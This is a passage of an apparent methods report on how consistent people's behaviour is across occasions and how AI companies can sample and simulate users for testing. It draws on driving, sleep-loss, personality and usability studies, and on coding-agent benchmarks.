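With an ICC of 0.20, the reliability of a person's average is 0.43 over three occasions, 0.56 over five and 0.83 over twenty. Stable differences between people therefore account for 83% of the variance among twenty-occasion averages, but still only 20% of the variance on any single occasion. *Life satisfaction, psychological stress, and present-moment attention* followed students over six sessions and found that differences between students made up only about 30% of the variance in life satisfaction, yet the reliability was close to 0.80. A gap of roughly that size is expected from the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives a reliability of 0.72 for an ICC of 0.30 over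 six sessions.

A persona based on all of a real user's messages can accurately describe that person's average behavior, but it may be of little use for predicting how they will behave in their next conversation.

### The Chameleon data

Chameleon is a dataset for measuring how much the psychology people express in writing changes between settings. Its history shows how much the choice of estimator matters. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts coming from three different subreddits (Reddit's discussion communities).

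Harry and colleagues analysed every post with two tools. SEANCE compares the words in a text with dictionaries of emotional and social language, while LangExtract used GPT-4o to pick out psychological patterns. GPT-4o then filled in four questionnaires as if it were the post's author, once with each tool's findings as a guide. This gave each post two sets of scores on 26 scales covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

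The paper reports that only 26% of the variance in SEANCE scores and 28% in LangExtract scores was between people, and concludes that "state beats trait". But it is doubtful that the calculation removed the chance differences between personal means. The paper describes a one-way random-effects model, which would normally remove them, but its limitations section says that sampling error in the means inflates the between-person variance, so that 26% is probably an upper bound. When Harry and colleagues combined the two sets of scores, the ICCs for all 26 scales fell between 0.25 and 0.30. With three posts per person, an uncorrected calculation gives 0.25 even if people don't differ at all.

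*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, confirms the problem. It applied a bias-corrected ICC to the SEANCE scores for five personality traits. The average was 0.013, or about 1%, and the figure for neuroticism was slightly negative. With three posts per person, the uncorrected share equals (1 + 2 × ICC) ÷ (4 − ICC), so an ICC of 0.013 gives 0.257, which rounds to the first paper's 26%. Nearly all of that 26% therefore seems to have come from having so few posts per person.

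The 1% figure applies to SEANCE and to those five traits. If Harry and colleagues used the same calculation for LangExtract, its 28% corresponds to a corrected ICC of about 0.05. That is still small, but more than chance would normally produce with this many users.

A low ICC could mean that people really change a lot between subreddits, or that the scores are mostly noise. Harry and colleagues give three reasons for ruling out noise. The first is that the ICCs were very similar across 26 scales, but pure noise would also produce very similar ICCs in a sample this large. When 1,667 people contribute three observations each, an ICC whose true value is zero has a standard error of only about 0.014, according to a formula of Ronald Fisher's that Mondal and colleagues reproduce. The uncorrected figures would scatter even less, by about 0.008 around 0.25.

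They also point out that two different scoring methods gave nearly the same ICC. But the floor of 0.25 depends only on the number of posts per person, so any two methods that detected few stable differences would both give an ICC near 0.25. The methods weren't fully independent either, since GPT-4o filled in the questionnaires for both.

The third argument is better. Harry and colleagues predicted how scores would differ in particular subreddits, and the results from both methods matched the predictions. For instance, posts in a personal finance forum scored higher on valuing security and achievement than posts in a general forum. Noise would not produce these differences, so some of the within-person variation must reflect the setting, though perhaps not much. The finance forum supplied 49 of the 5,001 posts, and even a shift of half a standard deviation in 1% of posts would explain only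 about 0.25% of the variance. The predicted differences therefore can't show that most of the within-person variation is real.

The strongest evidence of noise is that the two methods agree so poorly. If both measured neuroticism, for example, posts that scored high with one should tend to score high with the other. Across the 26 scales, the average correlation between the methods was 0.06, and the highest was 0.12. Ordinary differences in calibration, which is how Harry and colleagues explain the disagreement, can't produce correlations this low, because a correlation doesn't change when one method gives higher scores throughout or uses a wider range.

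They put more weight on another comparison, the correlation between the two methods' full profiles of 26 scores for each post, which averaged 0.71. However, they calculated this before standardising the scores, and the questionnaires use different ranges. If nearly everyone scores higher on kindness than on gambling, any two profiles will look alike, even those of different people. Comparing one user's SEANCE profile with a stranger's LangExtract profile would show how much of the 0.71 comes from this.

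A rough calculation shows that the data are compatible both with people who change a great deal from one subreddit to another and with people who hardly change at all. If the two methods are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, a correlation of 0.06 implies that about 6% of the variance in each method's scores is real information and the rest is noise. Stable differences between people make up about 1.3% of the total variance in the SEANCE scores and perhaps 5% in the LangExtract scores, which is anywhere from about a fifth to almost nine-tenths of the real information.

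Harry and Feng acknowledge that noise in individual posts remains in their data. Their correction removes chance differences between personal means but leaves this noise in the within-person share. They still describe almost all of the variation as happening within each person across situations, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Chameleon also cannot separate interaction from noise, because it has only one post per person in each subreddit. It is good evidence that a single post, scored this way, reveals very little about its author's lasting characteristics. Neither the 74% nor the 99% is a sound estimate of how much real users vary between occasions.

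For future work, Harry and colleagues suggest collecting posts from ten or more settings per person and checking the scores against what consenting users report about themselves during the day. Scoring each post several times and including two posts from each setting would also help.

### Where to get repeated observations

Companies can observe the same users repeatedly in four main ways, which differ most in how much the company knows about the user's state.

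| Source | Occasions per person | What the company knows about the user's state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Often hundreds | Very little | Users choose when to appear and what to ask |
| Panel with retests | Usually two or three | What users report at each session | Too few occasions to describe any one person |
| Diary sampling | Dozens | What users report at the time | People miss prompts when they are busy or ill |
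| Laboratory sessions | A few | The experimenter sets it | Artificial situations and high cost |

Usage logs are the cheapest source and record what people do, so they are useful for estimating the ICC of something like message length. But they rarely show why a person's behaviour changed. A short message at midnight could come from a tired user or from one with a simple question. When a household shares an account, the log records its members as one person, who looks more variable than any of them. Users who give up on the assistant disappear from the logs, often just when their behaviour would have been most informative.

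In a panel, the company invites the same people back after a few weeks and gives them equivalent tasks. Because the company sets the tasks, differences between questions aren't mistaken for differences between users or occasions. People may do better the second time because they have learned how the assistant works. A two-way model can separate that improvement from the other variation if everyone improves by a similar amount.

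In diary sampling, researchers prompt people on their phones several times a day. In *The modified German subjective vitality scale (SVS-GM)*, participants rated how energetic they felt. Differences between people accounted for 46% of the variance in the ratings, and variation within each person accounted for 54%. Diaries can also include short tests. Participants in *Ultra-brief Assessment of Working Memory Capacity* completed an average of 15 sessions of memory tasks on their phones over four days, and the researchers compared the results with laboratory measures. An AI company could ask people how tired or hurried they are, then give them a short task with the assistant.

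The crossed design requires putting the same people into the same state repeatedly, which an experimenter can do only in the laboratory. But the shares of variance then depend on how often the experimenter chose each state. In the invented example, people were tired in half the sessions, and the average loss of two details gave the situation a variance of 1. If users are tired in only one conversation out of fifty, the same loss produces a variance of about 0.08 (0.02 × 0.98 × 2²). A company can therefore measure how tiredness affects each user in the laboratory, but it needs diaries to find out how often its users are tired.

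## What repeated measurements of people have found

Psychologists, sleep researchers and traffic engineers have measured many ICCs for other activities, and the figures range from close to zero to above 0.9. A company that has not yet observed its own users repeatedly would need to know which of these figures, if any, applies to people using its assistant before borrowing one.

### Driving

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, studied how automated trucks would affect the human drivers around them. They put 63 people, most of them under 30, in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Each person drove the same 12.7 km of motorway up to four times, while the proportion of automated trucks in the traffic varied from 20% to 80%. They completed 241 drives in total, each lasting about eight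 minutes.

Differences between drivers accounted for 52–61% of the variance in the main driving measures, such as travel time and the share of time spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. They accounted for 66–67% of the variance in self-rated workload and simulator sickness, and 77% in heart rate. The road layout, the number of trucks and the order of the drives together explained 2–10%.

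However, each person completed all four drives in one session of about 65 minutes, so "stable" here means stable for about an hour. Someone who had slept badly would drive differently in all four, and the analysis would count this as a difference between drivers. Suppose differences between drivers make up 57% of the variance, and a third of that comes from people's condition on the day. If the same people had made each drive on a different day, the between-driver share would have been 38%. The data cannot show how large that fraction really is.

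Chen and colleagues also looked at much shorter periods. They picked out 487 stretches of at least 15 seconds in which someone followed one vehicle closely, and used a standard traffic model to estimate the time gap the driver was trying to keep. Only 16% of the variance in this gap was between drivers, while 29% was between drives by the same person and 55% was between stretches of the same drive. Some of that 55% is estimation error, because a stretch as short as 15 seconds gives an imprecise estimate. When Chen and colleagues kept only stretches of 30 seconds or more, the between-driver share rose to 37%.

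For whole drives, by contrast, the ICC for the average time gap was 0.62. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging, but this can't be the full explanation if the 16% figure is right. Averaging over the stretches in a drive can remove the 55%, but not the 29% that separates one drive from another, so the drivers' share can't exceed 16 ÷ (16 + 29), or 36%. The figures for longer stretches fit better, since they imply a ceiling of about 60%. The two measures also differ because the whole-drive average includes following at a distance, so it partly reflects how often a driver gets close to another vehicle.

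The estimated time gaps ranged from 1.0 second for the driver at the 10th percentile to 2.4 seconds for the driver at the 90th, or 26 to 63 metres at the typical speed in the simulator. The true range is probably narrower, because drivers supplied only about nine stretches each on average, and estimation error widens the spread. Knowing who was driving did little to improve predictions. When Chen and colleagues gave each driver a personal time gap, the prediction error on held-out stretches fell only from 0.352 to 0.339, and predictions improved for just 27 of 49 drivers.

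Research on real roads has also found both differences between drivers and changes within one driver. Chen and colleagues cite work by Ossen and Hoogendoorn showing that one set of model parameters cannot represent a population of drivers, and a 2015 study by Taylor and others in which a single driver's parameters changed within a trip. *Heterogeneity of Driving Behaviors in Different Car-Following Conditions* (Pariota, Galante and Bifulco, 2016) reports on 84 people who drove an instrumented car in Italy. The distance to the vehicle ahead had a standard deviation of 15.6 metres across all 600 periods of steady following. Within a single driver, the standard deviation averaged 9.5 metres.

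Pariota and colleagues conclude that variation across drivers is about 1.6 times as large as variation within them. But the 15.6 metres includes both kinds of variation. Squaring the two figures shows that within-driver variation makes up at least 37% of the variance, leaving at most about 63% between drivers. This is close to the simulator results and has the same weakness, because each person drove only once. Overtaking was also forbidden on this road, and the average driver followed only about three different vehicles. The effect of one slow lorry on several of a driver's measurements could therefore be mistaken for a trait of the driver.

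In *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation*, by Makridis, Anesiadou and colleagues, twenty volunteers took turns driving one car, each using it as their own for about two weeks. The researchers picked out sharp accelerations that other traffic did not seem to hold back, then scored how hard the driver had accelerated, allowing for the car's speed and capabilities. Drivers differed both in their typical score and in how much their scores varied. The most variable driver's scores had about twice the spread of the most consistent driver's.

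Makridis and colleagues do not report an ICC, but they publish the curve they fitted to each driver's scores. The means and variances of the 20 curves imply that only about 6% of the variance was between drivers, and one unusually aggressive driver accounts for about 40% of that 6%. Knowing who is driving therefore helps very little in predicting how hard the car will accelerate next.

### Sleep loss

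Sleep researchers have deprived the same people of sleep more than once, which lets them distinguish a person-by-situation interaction from noise. Their usual test is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which participants spend ten minutes responding as quickly as they can to a signal that appears at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. A response that takes longer than half a second counts as a lapse of attention.

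*Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures* (Chua, Yeo and colleagues, 2014) compared 12 healthy men on two occasions, 2.5 to 15 months apart, when they had stayed awake for at least 26 hours. The ICC was 0.79 for lapses and 0.58 for self-rated sleepiness. It was highest, at 0.92, for the proportion of time the men's eyelids covered their pupils.

Twelve men are too few to conclude that performance under sleep loss is more of a trait than the feeling of sleepiness. The 95% intervals for the ICCs run from roughly 0.43 to 0.93 for lapses and from 0.06 to 0.85 for sleepiness. The order also reverses when Chua and colleagues adjust for how each man did when rested. The ICC for lapses drops to 0.49 and is no longer statistically significant, while the one for sleepiness rises to 0.66. The adjusted figures are more relevant to a tester, because a man who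 has many lapses even when rested isn't necessarily more sensitive to tiredness than anyone else.

Dennis, Wohl and colleagues (2017), in *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, used larger groups and longer intervals. Twenty-three adults stayed awake for 36 hours on two occasions, a median of 210 days apart and at most nearly six years. Another 24 twice spent five nights with four hours in bed a night, typically about two years apart. The published ICCs are for the average of a person's two exposures, so the table converts them to single-exposure figures to make them comparable with those of Chua and colleagues.

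| | Lapses | Self-rated sleepiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues, 26 hours awake | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| The same, adjusted for rested results | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Dennis and colleagues, 36 hours awake | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| The same, change from rested results | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Dennis and colleagues, five short nights | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| The same, change from rested results | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The ICCs of 0.63 and 0.56 for the change in lapses are good evidence that how strongly a state affects someone can be a trait. Participants also differed widely during the 36 hours awake, with some averaging less than one lapse or error per test and others more than 20. But people who are sensitive on one task are not necessarily consistently sensitive on another. Dennis and colleagues also tested how well people could repeat strings of digits, and after five short nights, the change in this score had a single-exposure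 ICC of only about 0.03.

People's ratings of their own sleepiness were about as consistent as their performance, but the two were not clearly correlated. In the study by Dennis and colleagues, the correlation across people between sleepiness and lapses was 0.29 after a night without sleep and 0.27 after the short nights. Neither was statistically significant, although a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in groups this small. Chua and colleagues found no significant correlation either. However, people who felt less vigorous after a sleepless night did tend to respond more slowly (a correlation of about 0.6). Still, a company that asks its users how sleepy they are may get consistent answers that do not identify the users whom tiredness impairs most.

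A drug can also change people's state. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025) examined whether modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, helps the same people each time. Eleven Belgian student military pilots stayed awake for one night on modafinil and another on a placebo. At four in the morning, their average reaction time was 333 milliseconds with the drug and 383 with the placebo. The researchers calculated each pilot's benefit at each test as the difference between the two nights. The ICC of this benefit was 0.90 for reaction time, so the pilots whose reactions improved most at one hour were usually the ones who improved most at other hours. The effect on how sleepy they felt was much less consistent, with an ICC of 0.19.

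The 0.90 does not show that modafinil would help the same pilots most on another night. Each pilot had only one night on the drug and one on the placebo, so a pilot who happened to have a very bad placebo night would seem to benefit at every test. All 11 pilots also guessed correctly which night they had taken modafinil. Van Cutsem and colleagues recommend that future studies repeat both conditions, which would separate a lasting sensitivity to the drug from chance differences between nights.

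The pilots also rated their own performance after each test. On the placebo, these ratings correlated moderately with reaction time (−0.47), but on modafinil they did not correlate significantly. This may be a sign of overconfidence, as earlier research on the drug had suggested. Performance also varied less on modafinil, which may have made it harder for the pilots to judge their own.

### Personality from moment to moment

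Personality questionnaires measure what someone is like in general. In the diary studies that William Fleeson pioneered, people report how they have just been behaving, such as how talkative they were in the past half hour. Psychologists call these momentary levels *personality states*. *How Stable, Really?* describes a set of such studies by Fleeson and Gallagher, who found more variation within people than between them. They wrote that "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". Even so, people's general trait scores predicted their average behaviour well.

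Whole Trait Theory, which Fleeson and colleagues developed, reconciles these findings. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* summarises it as a model that combines traits and states. A state has the same content as the matching trait but doesn't last as long, so a usually quiet person can be highly extraverted for an hour. *Relating Neuroticism to Emotional Exhaustion* explains that Fleeson describes a person by the whole distribution of their states, because the average leaves out much of what they do.

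*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) cites ICCs of 0.18 to 0.33 for states of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Suppose the ICC for extraversion is 0.25, and one person's usual level is one standard deviation above the average while another's is one below. If both people's states follow a bell curve, the person with the lower usual level will be the more extraverted of the two at about one in five randomly chosen moments.

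*Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* also found, among 54 people, that variance within people was generally higher than variance between them. It calculated between-person variance from the raw differences in people's averages, which chance inflates, so the true gap between the two variances is probably wider.

*How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found a different result. Differences between people accounted for 54–67% of the variance in what they felt and thought, but only 31–55% of the variance in what they did. The gap was largest for neuroticism, at 67% for experiences and 31% for behaviours. These figures come from the same people, so a company cannot assume that users who consistently feel anxious will behave anxiously as consistently.

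The same study shows that the amount of variation can also be a trait, with some people reliably more changeable than others. For neurotic experiences, people's averages in one week correlated at 0.96 with their averages in the next, while the correlation for how much they fluctuated was lower but still substantial, at 0.69.

### Mental performance

Scores on mental tests are steadier than momentary behaviour, but they vary more than a single test result might suggest. Salthouse, Nesselroade and Berish (2006), in *Short-Term Variability in Cognitive Performance and the Calibration of Longitudinal Change*, gave 143 adults different versions of 13 cognitive tests in three sessions and found substantial variation within people on all 13. Nesselroade and Salthouse (2004), in *Methodological and Theoretical Implications of Intraindividual Variability in Perceptual-Motor Performance*, had already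 studied such variation in tasks that combine perception and movement. Across these and related studies by Salthouse's group, the standard deviation within a person averaged about half the standard deviation between people.

The within-person standard deviation is about half the between-person standard deviation, so the within-person variance is about a quarter of the between-person variance. This gives an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.75 to 0.80, depending on whether the between-person figure already includes some within-person variation.

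That ICC is also partly due to the choice of participants, who were between 18 and 97 years old in the 2006 study. If age accounted for half of the between-person variance, an ICC of 0.80 would fall to 0.67 among users of similar age, even though each person was as consistent as before.

People also differed widely in how much their scores varied between sessions, so Salthouse has proposed measuring change in units of a person's own usual variation. A five-point drop might be alarming in someone whose scores rarely move by more than two points, but unremarkable in someone whose scores often move by ten.

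*Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* notes that most of this research is about simple processes, typically reaction time. The research offers less guidance on more complex activities, such as explaining a medical problem to an assistant or noticing a mistake in its answer.

### Why the shares disagree

| Behaviour | One observation | Between-person share |
|---|---|---|
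| Hard acceleration on the road (Makridis and colleagues) | One acceleration, within two weeks of driving | about 6% |
| Preferred time gap in a simulator (Chen and colleagues) | At least 15 seconds, within one session | 16% |
| Personality states (*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*) | One moment in daily life | 18–33% |
| Average time gap in a simulator (Chen and colleagues) | A drive of eight minutes, within one session | 62% |
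| Lapses while sleep-deprived (Dennis and colleagues) | 36 hours awake, usually months apart | 69% |
| Cognitive tests (Salthouse and colleagues and related studies) | One test session | 75–80% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the behaviour itself, as the older adults' experiences and behaviours show, but much of it comes from how the researchers collected the data. Studies that treat a brief moment as one observation have the lowest between-person shares, because they keep the small fluctuations that an average over a whole drive or session smooths out. Collecting all of someone's observations within an hour raises the share, because their condition that day then counts as part of who they are.

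The range of situations matters just as much. In the two laboratory sleep studies, everyone had the same controlled surroundings and was equally short of sleep, so there were few outside reasons for a person's results to change. By contrast, the volunteers in the study by Makridis and colleagues drove wherever they liked for two weeks. Even within one experiment, the share of variance due to differences between people depends on how strongly the situation affects the behaviour. When Chen and colleagues measured the proportion of drivers' glances at vehicles that went to trucks, the number of trucks on the road explained 43% of the variance and differences between drivers explained 15%.

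An invented example shows how much the method alone can change the result. Suppose the variance in the length of users' messages has four parts, with 4 coming from stable differences between people, 2 from each person's changes from day to day, 3 from the situation, and 6 from fluctuation from message to message. Four research teams study these same users.

| Design | Calculation | Between-person share |
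|---|---|---|
| Single messages on different days, in any situation | 4 ÷ (4 + 2 + 3 + 6) | 27% |
| Single messages in one session, in one situation | (4 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2 + 6) | 50% |
| Averages of 12 messages, on different days, in one situation | 4 ÷ (4 + 2 + 0.5) | 62% |
| Averages of 12 messages, all in one session, in one situation | (4 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2 + 0.5) | 92% |

None of the teams made a mistake. Their figures differ because they measured different things. A company that wants to know how well one conversation predicts a user's next one, perhaps a week later and on another subject, needs a figure like the 27%. If it used the 92%, it would greatly overestimate how consistent its users are.

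The choice greatly affects how many conversations a test needs. To measure each user's average behaviour with a reliability of 0.8, the company would need three conversations per user if the ICC were 0.62, as for the average time gap in the simulator. It would need 63 if the ICC were 0.06, as for accelerations on the road. Both ICCs come from research on driving, so the company cannot work out how many conversations it needs even from a study of the same general activity. It has to measure the behaviour it cares about in its own users, over the period and in the situations that its claim covers.

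## Choosing which people to include

In 1952 Gilbert Daniels of the US Air Force published *The "Average Man"?*, a short report on whether designers could rely on the idea of an average airman. He had data on 4,063 flying personnel and chose ten body measurements that matter for clothing. He counted men as roughly average on a measurement if they were within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. There were 1,055 men of average height. Of these, 302 were also average in chest circumference, and 143 of those 302 were also average in sleeve length, but none were average on all ten measurements.

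We should expect this. If "average" means the middle 30% on each characteristic, and the characteristics are independent, the share of people who are average on *k* of them is 0.3ᵏ.

| Measurements | Average on all of them, if independent | Expected among 4,063 men | Daniels's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1,219 | 1,055 |
| 2 | 9% | 366 | 302 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 110 | 143 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10 | 28 |
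| 8 | 0.007% | 0.3 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.02 | 0 |

Body measurements are correlated (a tall man usually has long arms too), so Daniels's count of average airmen falls more slowly than it would if the measurements were independent. Vocabulary, patience and the habit of double-checking are probably less closely correlated, so an AI user who is average on ten such characteristics is likely to be even rarer than an airman who is average on ten body measurements.

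Testers still design for this user. *RealSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents (AI systems that write and edit software), uses the most common request style on each of four dimensions: casual, imperative, confident and not in the first person. Even if 70% of real requests had each of these features, and the features were independent, only 24% would have all four (0.7⁴).

A system that suits the average user may also work for others, because a chat assistant, unlike a fixed-size cockpit seat, can adapt to the person using it. Testers need to include less typical users to find out how quickly its performance declines as users get further from the average.

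### Which differences matter

Testers can't include every dimension on which people differ. If each dimension has three levels, such as low, medium and high, six dimensions give 729 combinations and ten give 59,049. A dimension is worth including if people who differ on it use the system differently or need different things from it. For the medicines assistant, this might be the number of medicines someone takes, how fully they describe a problem, or whether they admit to not understanding an answer. The difference should also be reasonably stable within each person. If a behaviour has a low ICC among the company's own users, it mostly reflects people's states, so choosing different people will not control it.

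*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated participants to test AI interviewers, which are chatbots that conduct research interviews. To choose the participants' traits, the researchers searched the literature on interviewing for characteristics that affect the interviewer's behaviour or the quality of the answers. They found 20 and merged most of them into six traits: knowledge of the topic, understanding of the questions, capacity for self-reflection, memory, wordiness and willingness to disclose sensitive information. Each simulated participant is low, medium or high on each trait. Age, ethnicity and similar facts appear only in a short profile that keeps the participant's identity consistent.

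Many testers begin with demographics, which recruitment agencies already have on file. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), Hu and Collier examined datasets in which people had judged subjective matters, such as whether a comment was toxic. Demographic, social and behavioural facts about these people explained less than 10% of the variance in their judgements. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained language models to predict individual people's judgements on five tasks. Adding demographic information improved the predictions, but largely because the models learned how particular raters judge rather than how demographic groups do.

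The 10% figure slightly understates how much demographics explain about the differences between raters. The total variance also includes differences between the comments and inconsistency within each rater, which no fixed characteristic of the rater could explain. If stable differences between raters made up 30% of the variance, for example, demographics would explain a third of those differences and leave two thirds unexplained.

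Demographic facts are also a poor way to specify how a simulated user writes. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had a language model rewrite 800 chat messages in the voices of different personas, and another model judged whether each rewrite had adopted the persona's writing style. It judged that 3.1% of rewrites had done so with no persona, 5.5% with a 13-word description that left out writing style, and 69.2% with a 280-word profile that covered it in detail. The short description was unlikely to score well because it omitted the trait being judged, but a tester who specifies a 68-year-old retired nurse and hopes the model will work out how she types is making the same omission.

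Demographic differences sometimes change how people use a system. Eyesight tends to worsen with age, and people reading in a second language may misunderstand an idiom. A regulator may also ask whether older people get worse service, and the test then has to include enough older people to answer, regardless of how much of the variance age explains. The share of variance explained can be misleadingly small for minorities. If 2% of users score one standard deviation below everyone else, group membership explains only about 2% of the variance, but the difference could matter a great deal to those users.

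### User types from real logs

Companies with existing users can look for user types in their logs. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of real sessions between software developers and coding agents. A language model assigns the user in each session to one of four types. Expert Nitpickers know exactly what they want and correct how the agent does it. Vague Requesters leave most details unspecified, and Mind Changers revise the goal itself. The fourth type, Other, is for sessions that are too short to judge or do not fit the other three types.

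*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2026) used the first three types, which cover about 80% of SWE-chat, to test how well language models find out what a user wants. Across 341 tasks, the opening request averaged 13 tokens (words or parts of words), while the full requirements, which the simulated user knew, averaged 193 separate items. The model under test could ask questions for up to 20 rounds before writing a requirements document. Another model then scored each item 1 if the document covered it, 0 if it was missing and −1 if the document contradicted it. The table gives the average scores.

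| Model | Expert Nitpicker | Vague Requester | Mind Changer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Every model did best with Expert Nitpickers. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since a model can't write down details that a vague user never provides. The six models rank in the same order in all three columns, so a company that only wanted to pick the best one could have tested one type of user. But it would have learned little about how well the model serves other users. Gemini-3.1-Pro and Qwen3-235B score almost the same with Expert Nitpickers, but Gemini scores about 60% higher with Vague Requesters.

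This is a problem for tests that include only the most common type. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) models its simulated user on Expert Nitpickers because they are the most common type in SWE-chat, but they are also the easiest to serve, at least when the task is to clarify requirements. *SWE-DIVE* (2026), however, tested coding agents with the same three types and found similar success rates for all of them. With only 11 tasks, it can't rule out a large difference. The agent turned failing tests into passing ones in two tasks with Expert Nitpickers, two with Mind Changers and one with Vague Requesters.

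The labels in SWE-chat describe sessions, so it is unclear how far they describe people. A developer might be an Expert Nitpicker when working on familiar code and a Vague Requester at the end of a long day. If the same developers appear in many sessions, counting how often each one keeps the same label would show whether these types are traits. The classifier also has to choose the dominant pattern when several fit, which makes the types look more distinct than they are. Two people asked by Chen and colleagues to identify simulated users' types from their conversations were right 95.8% of the time, but real developers are probably harder to sort.

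*UserSWE* (2026) crosses two dimensions of conversational style, calibrated on real sessions, to create eight personas instead of using ready-made types. The persona affects only the simulated user's wording, while a separate set of rules determines which piece of information the user reveals next. For example, if exported dates are a day early, a vague user might report, "The export looks off." Because the rules for choosing information are the same for every persona, testers can separate the effect of how users express themselves from the effect of how much they know.

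### Representative and coverage sampling

Once testers have chosen the dimensions, they need to decide between representative sampling, which keeps different kinds of users in their real proportions, and coverage sampling, which deliberately includes rare kinds of users. Suppose 2% of the medicine company's users take ten or more medicines, and the assistant fails in 10% of their conversations and 1% of everyone else's. A representative sample of 1,000 people with one conversation each would include about 20 of these users. Their conversations would produce two failures on average, with a 12% chance of none (0.9²⁰).

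If the company instead divides its users into ten groups and takes 100 people from each, it can expect ten failures in this group, enough to notice. But the overall failure rate in the sample is 1.9%, compared with 1.18% among real users, so the company would have to reweight the results to estimate average quality.

Representative sampling also works when nobody knows which differences matter. If left-handed people had some unexpected difficulty with the assistant, a random sample of users would include them in about the same proportion as they occur among all users. A coverage sample spans only the dimensions someone thought of. Coverage sampling is better when the claim is about the worst-served people, or when the system is new and the company doesn't yet know who will use it.

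Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, argue that simulated populations should cover the full range of users, because rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the critical failures. In their view, a test that matches the real proportions can therefore give a false sense of security. They also note that a population covering the full range can later be sampled in any desired proportions. Reweighting, however, cannot add a kind of user that a sample lacks.

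### How many people each group needs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a form of coverage sampling to medical devices. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, recommends that manufacturers test a device with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. The FDA considers groups distinct if a characteristic such as age would probably affect how they use the device, or if they perform different tasks with it. Nurses and patients who use the same pump at home would usually count as two groups.

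The number 15 comes partly from research on how many users it takes to find the faults in a design. The guidance cites a 2003 study in which Laura Faulkner had 60 people use software, then repeatedly drew random groups from the 60 and counted the problems each group had encountered. Groups of five found an average of 85% of the known problems, but the lowest-scoring group found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%.

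These problems had shown up among only 60 people, so most were fairly common. If a problem affects a proportion *p* of a group, the chance that at least one of 15 people encounters it is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵. That is 79% if the problem affects one person in ten, but only 14% if it affects one in a hundred. Testing 15 people is therefore enough to find common problems, but estimating an error rate takes far more people.

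The formula also shows why the minimum applies to each group separately. Suppose 5% of a device's users have poor eyesight, and 30% of those users misread the display while nobody else does. In a mixed sample of 15 users, each has a 1.5% chance of misreading it, so the test has only a 20% chance of revealing the problem. If all 15 people have poor eyesight, the chance is 99.5%.

An AI company would need more than one conversation per person to get the same assurance. A pump's display shows every patient the same thing in the same situation, but a chat assistant may word its answer clearly for one user and confusingly for another.

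### Generating people who differ

Simulated users are easy to recruit, but getting them to differ is hard. A language model asked for a varied set of people tends to produce agreeable, stereotypical ones. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore looked for a program that could generate a well-spread population for any setting.

The program takes a description of the setting, a list of dimensions and the number of personas required. A language model first writes brief outlines of the personas one at a time, assigning each a position on every dimension. It has the earlier outlines as context, so it can avoid repeating them. It then expands all the outlines into full personas in parallel, which saves time.

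Paglieri and colleagues used 50 questionnaires, all written by a language model, to score a program. The settings ranged from elderly villagers in Japan in 2010 to Greek soldiers at Troy. Most questionnaires covered two or three dimensions, such as attitudes to technology and to tradition. A language model played each persona and answered every question on a five-point scale. A persona's average answer on each dimension gives its position in a space with those dimensions, and six metrics describe how well a population fills that space.

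| Metric | What it measures | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of random points in the space that have a persona nearby | Higher |
| Convex hull volume | Size of the smallest convex shape that contains every persona | Higher |
| Average distance | Typical distance between two personas | Higher |
| Minimum distance | Distance between the two most similar personas | Higher |
| Dispersion | Radius of the largest empty region | Lower |
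| KL divergence | How far the population departs from an even spread | Lower |

A program could score well on any one of these measures without spreading its personas well across the space. For instance, a few extreme personas in the corners would give a large convex hull but leave the middle empty, so coverage and dispersion would be poor. For coverage, "nearby" means within a radius at which the same number of evenly spread points would cover 99% of the space.

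The search for a better program used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly modifies computer code and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from three hand-written programs and ran for 500 rounds in ten separate lines, or "islands". Each island kept its best program for every metric, for a total of up to 60 programs at a time. About every eight hours, the system replaced the weakest islands with copies from the strongest. It scored each candidate on 25 personas per questionnaire, and the search took about three days.

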